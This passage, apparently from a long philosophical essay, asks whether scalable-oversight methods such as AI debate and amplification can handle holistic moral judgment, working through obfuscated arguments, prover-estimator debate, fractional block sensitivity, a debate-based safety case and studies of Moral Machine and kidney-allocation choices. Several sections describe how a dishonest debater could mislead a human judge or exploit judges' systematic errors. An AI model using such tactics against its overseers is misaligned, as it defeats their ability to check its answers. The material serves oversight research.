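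Harth thinks this is closer to bad news for the schemes than good news. If he is right, all thinking consists of steps that the thinker can't inspect and that nobody can divide further. A scheme then has to teach people new abilities of this kind or rely on the ones they have. People usually need long experience with many examples to learn such abilities, far more than either scheme has time for. The remaining option is to choose an H who is already an expert.

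The clinic could pick someone who has dealt with difficult cases for thirty years, and particularists should approve, since Dancy thinks we learn from experience what differences cruelty can make. But an expert's ability may work only on the kind of material she learned it from. A chess master who can assess a position at a glance might do much worse with a separate report on each piece. Someone who can tell from a nurse's manner that she is frightened might not be able to tell from a two-line summary by a copy of X.

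### Naming what the other side left out

In debate, how anyone reached a verdict matters less, as long as a debater can defend it in a way the judge can follow. A verdict that ignores a disabler is therefore easy to attack. In the vacation debate from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, one debater cites Alaska's warm summers and the other replies that it is January. The date means that the warm summers are no reason at all to go, so it is a disabler in Dancy's sense. The second debater only has to name a fact whose effect the judge will see, and doesn't need a principle about when warmth counts or a number for how much.

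At the clinic, if Bob argues for silence because the nurse promised it, Alice can bring up the threats. Training gives her a motive to look for such facts, because they win debates. A copy of X that answers H's question about genetics has no such motive. But Alice has to know about the threats. Shah notes that a debater who is supposed to expose a lie needs all the information the liar is using.

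The judge must also recognise a disabler when told of one. A judge who learns of the threats might think the promise binds regardless, or might weigh the threats against it as one more reason to tell the sister. As with the funny remark, the difference between cancelling a consideration and outweighing it can change the verdict. Alice can say that the threats cancel the promise, but that is a moral claim, and the judge can't verify it by looking in the file. If Bob disputes it, the debate may end on the kind of statement that Harth says nobody can split.

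Bob can name disablers too, including false ones. He might say that the sister once betrayed a confidence herself, so her interest in knowing no longer counts. If holists are right that many facts can disable a reason in some circumstances, the judge can't reject Bob's claim just because it is unusual. Alice might answer that the sister was nine years old at the time, and Bob might have a reply to that. The honest side has an advantage only if the judge can tell which of these replies work.

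Irving and Askell found in informal trials that judges can easily misunderstand what is being debated. They had two experts debate a question in theoretical computer science, with one of them lying, and showed the transcript to laypeople. Even the layperson who was present during the debate thought the liar was honest. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't know to correct the mistake. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Alice might similarly spend a whole debate proving that the threats took place, to a judge who believed her from the start but thought they were irrelevant. If the judge could ask why the threats mattered, Alice would know to argue that instead.

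Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias will end up with better answers, but one who enjoys hearing a bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. If so, debate works only for judges above some level of ability. They present this as only an intuition, and add that the level may vary greatly from one question to another, so a person who judges debates about vacations well might judge debates about medical confidentiality badly.

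Some defenders of debate and amplification hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, whereas nobody announces the correct answer to the clinic's question, so it is harder to identify people who judge it well.

### What a verdict in parts could get wrong

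Calling a decomposed verdict mistaken requires some idea of the correct one. Irving and Askell set aside whether some actions are objectively and universally good, because developers can't yet train toward that sense of "good". They aim instead for the answer a person would give if they weren't limited by bias, knowledge or time, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*.

They are not sure it is well defined for real people. They quote Sugden's warning that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone shell, which suggests that removing the errors might not uncover a definite set of views. They also expect some disagreements to survive reflection. In such cases they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to wait while people deliberate further. They think waiting is usually safe, but at the clinic the sister might become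 pregnant in the meantime.

This standard suits the particularist fairly well. Someone with complete knowledge and endless time would consider the whole case, so the ideal Irving and Askell describe is a judgment of the whole case by an improved version of a person.

Mathematical work on debate often uses a different standard. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) take the example of a model that drafts long contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every draft would be far too expensive. They represent human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question, and treat that judgment as the definition of what is correct. They then prove that, under certain assumptions, two competing models can establish the right result with a fixed number of questions to the oracle, however long the reasoning.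 Roughly, a few human judgments can verify anything that very extensive human reflection could have verified. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could, in principle, have checked in full.

A holist can accept the theorem but question the standard it assumes. That standard, "extensive reflection", is a long computation that consults a person at certain steps, with a question of limited length each time. If each question covers only a fragment of the case, the standard is itself made up of judgments about fragments, and a debate that matches it perfectly will reproduce its mistakes. The objection disappears if the whole case fits into one question, because the person can then judge everything together. The clinic's problem might be short enough for this, at two pages, but a transit plan would be too long.

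The earlier proofs treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so those judgments can't be mistaken. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point this out and build a model in which the person can make mistakes. The person questions a single AI system about a claim, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI system always answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 95 percent of the time, a true claim has a guaranteed chance of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of surviving ten checks.

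The protection against false claims depends on each check having a known chance of exposing one. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a conference schedule has to meet J requirements. If it contains a conflict, it fails at least one of them, so checking one at random finds the problem with a probability of at least 1/J. A bad recommendation to the clinic may contain no false statement for a check to find. The nurse did promise and patients do rely on secrecy, and the fault is in what the recommendation leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' model also applies only to statements that are definitely true or false, and philosophers dispute whether moral verdicts are.

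Defenders have a further reply for very large cases. If a public inquiry produces 50,000 pages of evidence, no one will judge all of it together. People can either split the question or rely on the impressions of someone who has read a summary. It seems unfair to criticize a verdict reached by splitting the question for differing from a whole-case judgment that nobody can make.

The particularist can reply that an answer can fall short of a standard even if nobody can consult that standard. A wrong total for the number of primes below a trillion was wrong before anyone could count them. Irving and Askell can't easily disagree, because they hold that a right answer exists even where no human can give it. Defenders can still fairly say that pointing to an ideal judge does not provide a better method. This is a good reply for the inquiry, but it has less force for the clinic, where a person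 could read the relevant papers in an afternoon and judge the whole case.

### What the 2025 safety case requires of people

A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a system will be safe where its developers intend to use it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving has continued to develop debate. They restrict the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. They explicitly exclude questions that involve value judgments, so the safety case would not cover the clinic even if it succeeded completely.

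The sketch compares debate with an ideal procedure, M, that would work through every possible argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge deciding each path. M would take far too much computation to run, so debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with a practical amount. Developers would then have to show that M's answers are mostly true, which they can't do unless the human judgments that go into it are good.

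Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic mistakes by the judges, such as a tendency to accept claims that appeal to the emotions. Random mistakes do not worry them, because these should cancel out during training. A developer would have to show that the judges' systematic error is limited, and that the model simulating the judges adds only limited systematic error of its own. Buhl and colleagues measure the judges' error "with respect to reality", whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues use human judgment to define what is correct.

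To estimate that error, developers could run trial debates. In mathematics they could compare the judges' decisions with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. In other subjects they could check whether the decisions look reasonable and avoid familiar biases, but this would miss unfamiliar biases. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable, which the sketch does not settle. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

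Buhl and colleagues also list ways M itself could go wrong, and two of these would trouble a particularist. One is that people may know some truths only through rules of thumb they have picked up from many examples, and be unable to defend them step by step. Their example is a researcher's taste in projects, but McDowell says something very similar about moral judgment.

The other problem is that a word can change meaning between parts of an argument. Suppose that on one branch "promise" means any assurance, and a judge correctly finds that the nurse gave one. On another branch it means a freely given assurance, and a second judge correctly finds that promises are strong reasons. Together these findings seem to show that the clinic has a strong reason for secrecy, though neither judge has made a mistake. Some versions of debate let one debater cross-examine the other about such inconsistencies.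 The version in the sketch does not, but Buhl and colleagues hope later ones will combine the two approaches.

A follow-up post from the institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate some systematic error. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε, though nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers with any he likes, but only on a fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds whichever answers Bob changes, so it can't depend on one doubtful human answer.

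It is hard to say which questions the fraction refers to. Suppose ε is 1 percent and coerced promises come up in one ordinary question in 10,000. People could be wrong about every coerced promise and still be far below the limit, and trained debaters might steer their arguments towards those promises. Developers could instead count the questions that trained debaters raise, which they can observe, but they would still be assuming that people seldom get those questions wrong.

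A comment on the post uses an example about computer programs to describe the opposite problem. Applied to the clinic, all the questions relevant to the case may make up less than 1 percent of the total. Bob could then overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice could not win even with an excellent argument.

In another comment, someone asks how ε could be measured without known answers to compare with. The response is that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and more time. For the clinic's question, that would mean giving experienced people the whole file and as much time as they need, then checking how often their verdicts differ from those others reached by splitting the question into parts.

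## How easily one overlooked fact can overturn a verdict

If the clinic has ten good reasons to tell the sister, a mistake about one of them usually won't change its verdict, but if the verdict depends on the absence of ten disablers, a mistake about any one of them can overturn it. Theorists of debate have found a way to measure this difference, from which they can work out how much checking a debate needs.

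### Errors that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, but debaters often can't locate an error like this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, though neither could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

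Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether x is prime and see that it is not, but nobody has published a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob would have to factor x to know which. If he picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor, and Alice can then divide that range in the same way.

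An honest argument may look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, every step the judge checks seems fine, one debater says the whole argument is sound, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of any final step was about 100 percent versus 96 percent. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

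They expect amplification to have the same problem. H may ask a subquestion that X can't answer, and H can't always tell whether a tree of questions is sound or contains X's guesses without unpacking the whole tree.

At the clinic, Bob might suspect from the nurse's behaviour that something cancelled the promise of secrecy, but not know whether it was a threat, a lie or a misunderstanding. If Alice denies each possibility separately, Bob has to choose which one to contest.

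### Giving Bob probabilities to estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim. In each round, Alice gains points and Bob loses the same number if his new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgment replaces his estimates.

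Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. Alice has to point to an error in his figures, but she will probably pick a true subclaim, where he is off by only one percentage point, and so score almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, can always find estimates that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth.

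The proof assumes that Bob can draw on the same abilities as Alice. In the discussion below a summary of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger Alice could lead Bob into arguments that only she can navigate.

The protocol is harder for an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true but depends on all 100 of its subclaims, which are also true. Bob can insist that the claim is certainly false while giving each subclaim only a 1 percent chance of being false. These estimates are consistent, because Bob could believe that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Bob is completely wrong about the claim, but Alice can only show that he is off by one percentage point on any one subclaim.

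Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice to split her claims in a *stable* way. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the claim that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and joined the paper.) Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice who uses an unstable split, so instability doesn't make the method less safe. It does make the method less useful, because some true claims will lose when the only arguments Alice can find for them are too unstable.

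Nobody knows how many true claims are like this. Barnes, replying to the summary, praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the physics trials might have done better with arguments that relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The smallest ρ for which a split is stable is its *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity computer scientists already used for other purposes. Ana's promise to drive her cousin's friend to the airport is a small enough case to work out by hand.

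Alice says that Ana should go. Her sub-answers are that Ana promised, that the friend will benefit, that nobody threatened Ana, and that the early start is a burden. With the numbers used earlier, a mistake about the promise, the benefit or the threats would overturn the verdict, but a mistake about the early start would not, since without that burden Ana would have even more reason to go.

A *sensitive block* is a group of sub-answers such that changing all of them together, and nothing else, changes the verdict. To find ρ, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, and make the total as large as possible:

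ρ = the maximum of Σ w_B, summed over all sensitive blocks B

subject to one condition for each sub-answer: the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Roughly, ρ counts the separate ways to overturn the verdict, and blocks that overlap have to share their weight. In Ana's case, the promise, the benefit and the absence of threats are each a block on their own, so ρ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

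A second calculation always gives the same number. Give each sub-answer i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, chosen so that the weights within every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and make the total as small as possible:

ρ = the minimum of Σ tᵢ, summed over all sub-answers i

For Ana, the promise, the benefit and the threats each get a weight of 1, and the early start gets 0. Bob can use these weights to decide where to look for a mistake.

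Sometimes several errors are needed to change the result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 60 papers and Alice says that 40 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 30 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 10 of her 40. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 10/40 = 1/4 chance of finding an error. In the second calculation, each of the 40 gets a weight of 1/10, so ρ = 40 × 1/10 = 4.

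If Alice instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one mistake would erase her majority, and ρ = 50. Li and colleagues think people should distrust such arguments anyway when every step depends on imprecise human judgment.

### How the October 2026 protocol works

Li and colleagues use this measure in a new form of debate, which they published in October 2026. Before it starts, everyone agrees on a combination rule, a number of rounds, d, and an upper limit for ρ. Alice states her answer to the question. Each round then has three steps:

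1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. If her sub-answers don't lead to her answer under the combination rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her split. If it is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random for the next round, choosing subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σt.

After d rounds, a person judges the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it, and Bob wins otherwise.

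Suppose Alice's original answer is wrong. Correct sub-answers would have led to the correct answer, so at least one of hers is wrong, and correcting all her mistakes would change the result. Her mistakes therefore form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob thus picks one of her mistakes with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies at each level below, so his chance of following the error to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ.

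With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob has a 1/64 chance of exposing a wrong answer in a single debate. One debate is therefore weak evidence, but over about 190 repetitions, he has a 95 percent chance of exposing the wrong answer at least once. If each claim splits into 60 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 216,000 judgments.

Bob only has to understand how Alice's sub-answers fit together. He doesn't need to know which are wrong, so Alice gains no advantage from knowing where the flaw is when he doesn't. The guarantee also covers each individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that Alice can find splits below the limit and answer the subclaims.

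A cleverer protocol could not do much better. Li and colleagues prove that if every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 95 percent reliability, the minimum is 58 judgments. This bound holds even if the checker can see the entire tree, has Bob's honest help and can question Alice without limit. Whatever the checker plans to look at, there is some sensitive block it will probably miss, so it would probably not notice if the answers in that block were different.

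This lower bound assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgment is a black box, which the checker can consult but not look inside. Theorists have found much stronger methods for problems where the checker can read the code that defines a correct answer. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, though they hope there is another way around the black-box assumption.

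### Nine considerations and twenty disablers

None of these researchers applies the measure to ethics, but a made-up moral rule shows how it would work. Suppose a verdict holds if at least five of nine supporting considerations and none of m possible disablers are present. Alice claims that all nine considerations and none of the disablers are present.

To overturn her verdict, she would have to be wrong about at least five of the considerations or about any one disabler. Each consideration therefore gets a weight of 1/5 and each disabler a weight of 1, so

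ρ = 9 × 1/5 + m = 1.8 + m

The table shows what this means for a debate of three rounds in which every claim splits in the same way.

| Possible disablers, m | ρ | Cost of three rounds, ρ³ | Claims at the bottom of the full tree, (9 + m)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | about 6 | 729 |
| 1 | 2.8 | about 22 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 21.8 | about 10,360 | 24,389 |

Debate takes far less work than checking everything when there are no disablers, but with twenty it saves little more than half of that work. McKeever and Ridge argued that the list of disablers must be finite, but a finite list can still take too much work to check.

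The alternatives also have drawbacks. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's honest strategy using every possible combination of sub-answers, and 29 subclaims have 2²⁹ combinations, or about 537 million. The doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 could need only one human judgment, but Alice would first have to write out all 24,389 claims at the bottom.

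Moral verdicts can require a lot of checking even without holism, although the table might give the impression that holism is the cause. The rule with no disablers counts the considerations and gives each the same weight. If only five of the nine are present, losing any one of them would overturn the verdict, so ρ = 5 and the checking required for three rounds is 125. This verdict is purely additive, yet it takes nearly six times as much checking as the one with nine considerations and a possible disabler.

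An opponent might say that the rule with disablers is additive too. Suppose each consideration counts for 1 point and each disabler for −5, and the verdict holds if the total is at least 5. Even nine considerations and one disabler total only 4, so these weights always produce the right verdict. But as with Ana's promise, they treat a disabler as an opposing reason.

The comparison still holds if we replace the disabler with a fact that reverses the other nine considerations, as cruelty did with the boy's pleasure in squashing worms. The verdict then requires at least five of the nine considerations when the reversing fact is absent, and fewer than five when it is present. No fixed weights can reproduce this rule, because adding all nine considerations would have to raise the total in one case and lower it in the other. Yet when all nine are present and the reversing fact is absent, ρ is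 still only 2.8. A close verdict can therefore be harder to check than a secure one, even if the close verdict is additive and the secure one is not.

The same numbers apply to amplification, where ρ limits how far errors in the sub-answers can spread. Suppose all nine considerations are present, all twenty disablers are absent, and H applies the rule correctly to the replies from copies of X. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, H's error rate can be as high as 21.8 percent, or about 18 percent if the copies err independently. With no disablers on the list, H's error rate is at most 1.8 percent.

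In all these examples, the disablers are absent. If the patient did threaten the nurse, and no other disabler is present, H can go wrong only if the copy that looks for threats misses them. To show in a debate that the promise does not count, Alice only has to name the threats, so ρ is 1. Showing that nothing cancels the promise takes more work.

One way to lower ρ for that claim is to replace the twenty questions about disablers with a single question suggested by Väyrynen's hedged principles, whether the nurse freely gave the patient something to rely on. If a person can answer that question reliably, ρ falls from 21.8 to 2.8. But if the person can't, and Alice has to split the question into the original twenty in the next round, the change lowers Bob's chance of picking a particular disabler that Alice has wrongly denied from 1 in 21.8 to 1 in 56, because he has to pick the combined question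 first (1/2.8) and then the right disabler (1/20).

### When Bob knows where to look

Bob has this problem only if he can't tell where the mistake is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study the opposite case, in which both debaters can solve any problem. Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge only needs to read which step Bob means and check it. For a calculation of about a million yes-or-no steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it.

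Bob is in this position if he has seen the note about the nurse's tears and worked out what happened. He can raise the threats at once, whether the list contains twenty disablers or two thousand. So ρ matters most when Bob has only a general suspicion, or when the evidence for a disabler is scattered across a long file. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flawed subclaim may be far harder than producing one, as with the factors of x.

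Their proof also assumes that the person's final judgment is correct. With twenty disablers and three rounds, a dishonest Alice might lose as few as one debate in 10,360 because of her mistake. A person who misjudges one question in 1,000 would make an honest Alice lose about ten times as often. Repeating the debate would then produce many more false alarms than discoveries.

The damage can grow if the debaters learn from these verdicts. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that debaters could learn to answer correctly after at most d mistakes if the judge were always right. (Here d is not the number of rounds.) If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d, even if the debaters cooperate.

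### What everyone has to agree on first

The protocol is compatible with holism about reasons. Li and colleagues allow the combination rule to use the original question, so it can treat a promise differently from a joke, and it need not give a fact the same significance in every case. But the rule must be "a rather simple and efficient algorithm" that everyone accepts before the debate begins. Particularists who think that no finite rule leads from reasons to verdicts will say that nobody could write such an algorithm for ethics.

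The rule doesn't have to handle every case, since it may reject a split that people can't easily confirm is valid. A particularist could perhaps accept a rule for routine promises on these terms. But someone would still have to recognize which promises are routine, and on Dancy's view that requires looking at the whole situation.

Barnes and Christiano tried a method that doesn't require an agreed rule. Each round of their debates also included the question of which answer was better, given all the claims made in that round. If one debater's statements were all true but misleading together, the other could choose to debate that question. This gives a holist a way to object, but the judge may then have to decide how the considerations combine without any rule.

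A disabler that is missing from the list causes a different kind of failure from one that is hard to check. Suppose the patient later released the nurse from the promise, but the agreed rule mentions threats and lies but not release. Alice can defend secrecy and answer every subclaim truthfully. She has made no mistake for Bob to find, so he can't expose her, however often they repeat the debate. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it holds only when correct sub-answers always lead to the correct verdict.

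Fractional block sensitivity does not show when disablers are missing from the list. If Alice leaves out nineteen of the twenty disablers in the made-up rule, ρ drops from 21.8 to 2.8, and her argument falls within a limit that the complete list would exceed. Someone who knows about promises has to notice that the list is too short before the debate starts.

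## Whether people's moral judgments add up feature by feature

The rule with nine considerations and twenty disablers was an illustration, but several groups of researchers have looked for the rules behind people's actual moral judgments. They ask people to choose between cases that differ in a few listed features, then fit formulas to the choices. If a formula with one fixed weight per feature predicts the choices as well as any other, H might lose little by judging the features separately. If the best formula needs interaction terms, like the one that cancels the weight of Ana's promise when her cousin threatens her, H has to know which features to consider together.

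### How many interactions there could be

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every case. An additive formula needs ten weights, one for each feature. Giving every pair of features its own adjustment adds 45 terms, and giving every trio one adds another 120. If every combination may matter, the number of terms is

10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

The number of features in a term is its *order*, so the term for Ana's coerced promise has order two. Including a constant, the full formula has 1,024 terms, which is also the number of different cases that ten yes-or-no features can describe. The formula can therefore match any set of verdicts, and fitting it to 1,023 of the cases doesn't help predict the verdict on the last one.

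High-order combinations are also rare. If each feature is present in one case in ten, independently of the others, then 10,000 cases will include about 100 with a given pair of features, ten with a given trio and one with a given set of four. H′, the model that imitates H, might learn how threats affect promises from 100 examples, but it could hardly learn anything from one. So a few pairwise interactions are manageable, and many of Dancy's examples need no more. The half-joking promise that nobody took seriously is harder, because the tone, the laughter and the silence only matter together.

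Ten features is also a short list. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected people's judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum and sorted the reasons they gave into 60 values. The ten most common values made up only 35.2 percent of mentions. Sixty values can form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 trios.

### The Moral Machine

The largest set of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. People in more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contained twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and cats. Some were crossing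 legally and some illegally. The car would hit one group if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved.

Their additive model gave each kind of character a fixed value, with one penalty for swerving and another for crossing illegally. With 22 weights, it correctly predicted 75.6 percent of decisions not used to fit it. A neural network with over 3,000 adjustable numbers, which could in principle represent interactions among any number of features, reached 76.8 percent. Agrawal and colleagues then looked for the dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most, worked out what the additive model was missing, and added terms for it. After four rounds, the simpler model also reached 76.8 percent. Because people disagree about the same dilemma, even predicting the majority's choice every time would be right only 80.4 percent of the time. The added interactions therefore closed about a quarter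 of the gap between the additive model and the best possible score.

The gain is about one decision in 80, but the additive model's mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of dilemma. In one, a human was crossing illegally in front of the car, and the car could swerve and hit an animal that was crossing legally. The model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between the human and the animal. It predicted that 70 percent of people would let the car kill the human, but only 30 percent did. The model's overall score did not show that it was wrong about a whole class of cases.

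Agrawal and colleagues corrected this mistake with a single new feature, which records whether the choice is between humans and animals. Expressing the same thing with the original list of characters would take an interaction of order twenty or more. The order of an interaction therefore depends partly on how someone has described the cases, and a well-chosen question can replace a very complicated formula. A more mechanical search did worse. The researchers started with all the two-way and three-way terms, about 1,500, and repeatedly discarded those that made no clear difference, but the resulting model got only 75.8 percent right.

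Some of the interactions look like moral insight. Suppose the car must hit either a boy or an old man. Now add a man to each side. In an additive model the two men cancel out, so the choice should stay the same. When the boy's side was crossing legally and was in the car's path, 88 percent of people saved it with or without the extra man. When it was crossing illegally, 64 percent saved the boy alone and 52 percent saved the boy with the man. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for crossing illegally but don't excuse an adult. In the particularists' terms, the boy's age attenuates a reason against saving him. They tested this again in an experiment they had registered in advance, and three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. (Their supplementary table lists these differences in the opposite direction from the text, possibly because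 somebody swapped two column headings.)

Another interaction looks more like prejudice. In some cases there was no crossing signal, so people couldn't tell whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. When a woman or an athlete was in the car's path, their choices fell about halfway between those they made for legal and for illegal crossing. When it was a man or a large person, they chose almost as if the person had been crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people were less inclined to save these pedestrians and so assumed they were at fault. A formula needs an interaction term to predict these choices, but few people would want an AI system to learn that interaction.

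These results come from pooling everyone's decisions, which can create interactions that aren't present in any one person's judgments. If everyone adds up features but weights them differently, the average of their choices may not match any additive formula. Pooling can also hide interactions that go in opposite directions for different people.

Many summaries of the Moral Machine data can't show interactions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares AI systems with people on nine numbers, each the average effect of changing one factor. A factor that raised someone's chance of being saved by 20 points in half the cases and lowered it by 20 points in the other half would score zero. Kagan's warning against inferring a feature's effect everywhere from one pair of cases applies to averages too.

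### One person at a time

Researchers can avoid the problem with pooling by fitting a separate formula to each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 Moral Machine participants in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. The additive formula predicted 60.1 percent of the choices not used to fit it. Adding a term for every pair of characters reduced this to 58.1 percent.

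This is weak evidence against interactions. Twenty kinds of character form 190 pairs, and each person had made only about 69 choices, so the larger formula mostly fit chance patterns in the sample. Wojtowicz and colleagues also attribute the result to overfitting. There was hardly enough data even for the additive formula, whose probability estimates were worse overall than assigning every choice a 50% probability.

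They had much more data on who should receive a donated kidney. Seventy-seven people each made about 480 choices between two patients who differed in features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. The additive formula predicted the choice correctly 87.8 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.1 percent when each feature's effect was allowed to level off or speed up, so that a tenth extra year of life could count for less than the first. The improved formula is still additive because the value of the tenth year doesn't depend on the patient's other features.

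People answered some questions more than once and contradicted themselves on 6.9 percent of these, so no formula could do better than 93.1 percent on the repeated questions. The curved additive formula got 92.5 percent. This leaves very little for interactions to explain, and is the best evidence in these studies that some moral judgments add up.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions between features in people's choices about kidney allocation, using a model in which one feature could change how all the others counted. Compared with logistic regression, a standard additive method, the model did no better for a group of 15 people and one percentage point better for a group of 40.

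| Choices | Additive formula | With interactions | Interactions the study could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, everyone pooled | 75.6% | 76.8% | Any order, if common enough in the data |
| Moral Machine, 200 people separately | 60.1% | 58.1% | Pairs only, with 69 choices per person for 190 pairs |
| Kidneys, 15 people separately | 90% | 90% | Mainly pairs that include one chosen feature |
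| Kidneys, 40 people separately | 89% | 90% | Mainly pairs that include one chosen feature |

For one participant, the extra years a patient would gain seemed to matter only if the patient had no dependents, so having dependents worked like a disabler. But the model with this interaction predicted 78 percent of that participant's choices and the additive model predicted 76 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Cousins and colleagues also assumed that more of a given feature could only help a patient or only hurt. With their model, they could therefore find a reason that stops counting in some cases, but apparently not one that favors a patient in some cases and counts against the patient in others.

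They also ran a test on simulated people whose decision rules they knew. One simulated person gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having any dependents and a point for having waited more than six years, plus some random noise. Logistic regression has the wrong structure for this person because it assumes that each extra dependent or year counts the same. It still predicted 74 percent of the choices, compared with 76 percent for the model that recovered the rule. Models with similar accuracy can therefore describe very different ways of judging.

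### What people say they are doing

Interviews can reveal reasoning that choices don't. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people in the United States to think aloud as they chose between kidney patients. Afterwards, many said the best description of what they had done was giving each feature a weight and adding the weights, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. The reasons they gave while choosing were more varied, and half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One thought a child losing a parent was so terrible that it made no difference whether the patient had one child or two. An additive formula can accommodate this by giving weight to the first child and none to the second.

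Two participants described an interaction between features, saying that a patient's children should count only if the children are young, or if the patient is young enough for that to be likely. The profiles in the study listed neither the children's ages nor the patient's, so fitting a formula to these participants' choices could not have revealed the interaction, no matter how many choices they made.

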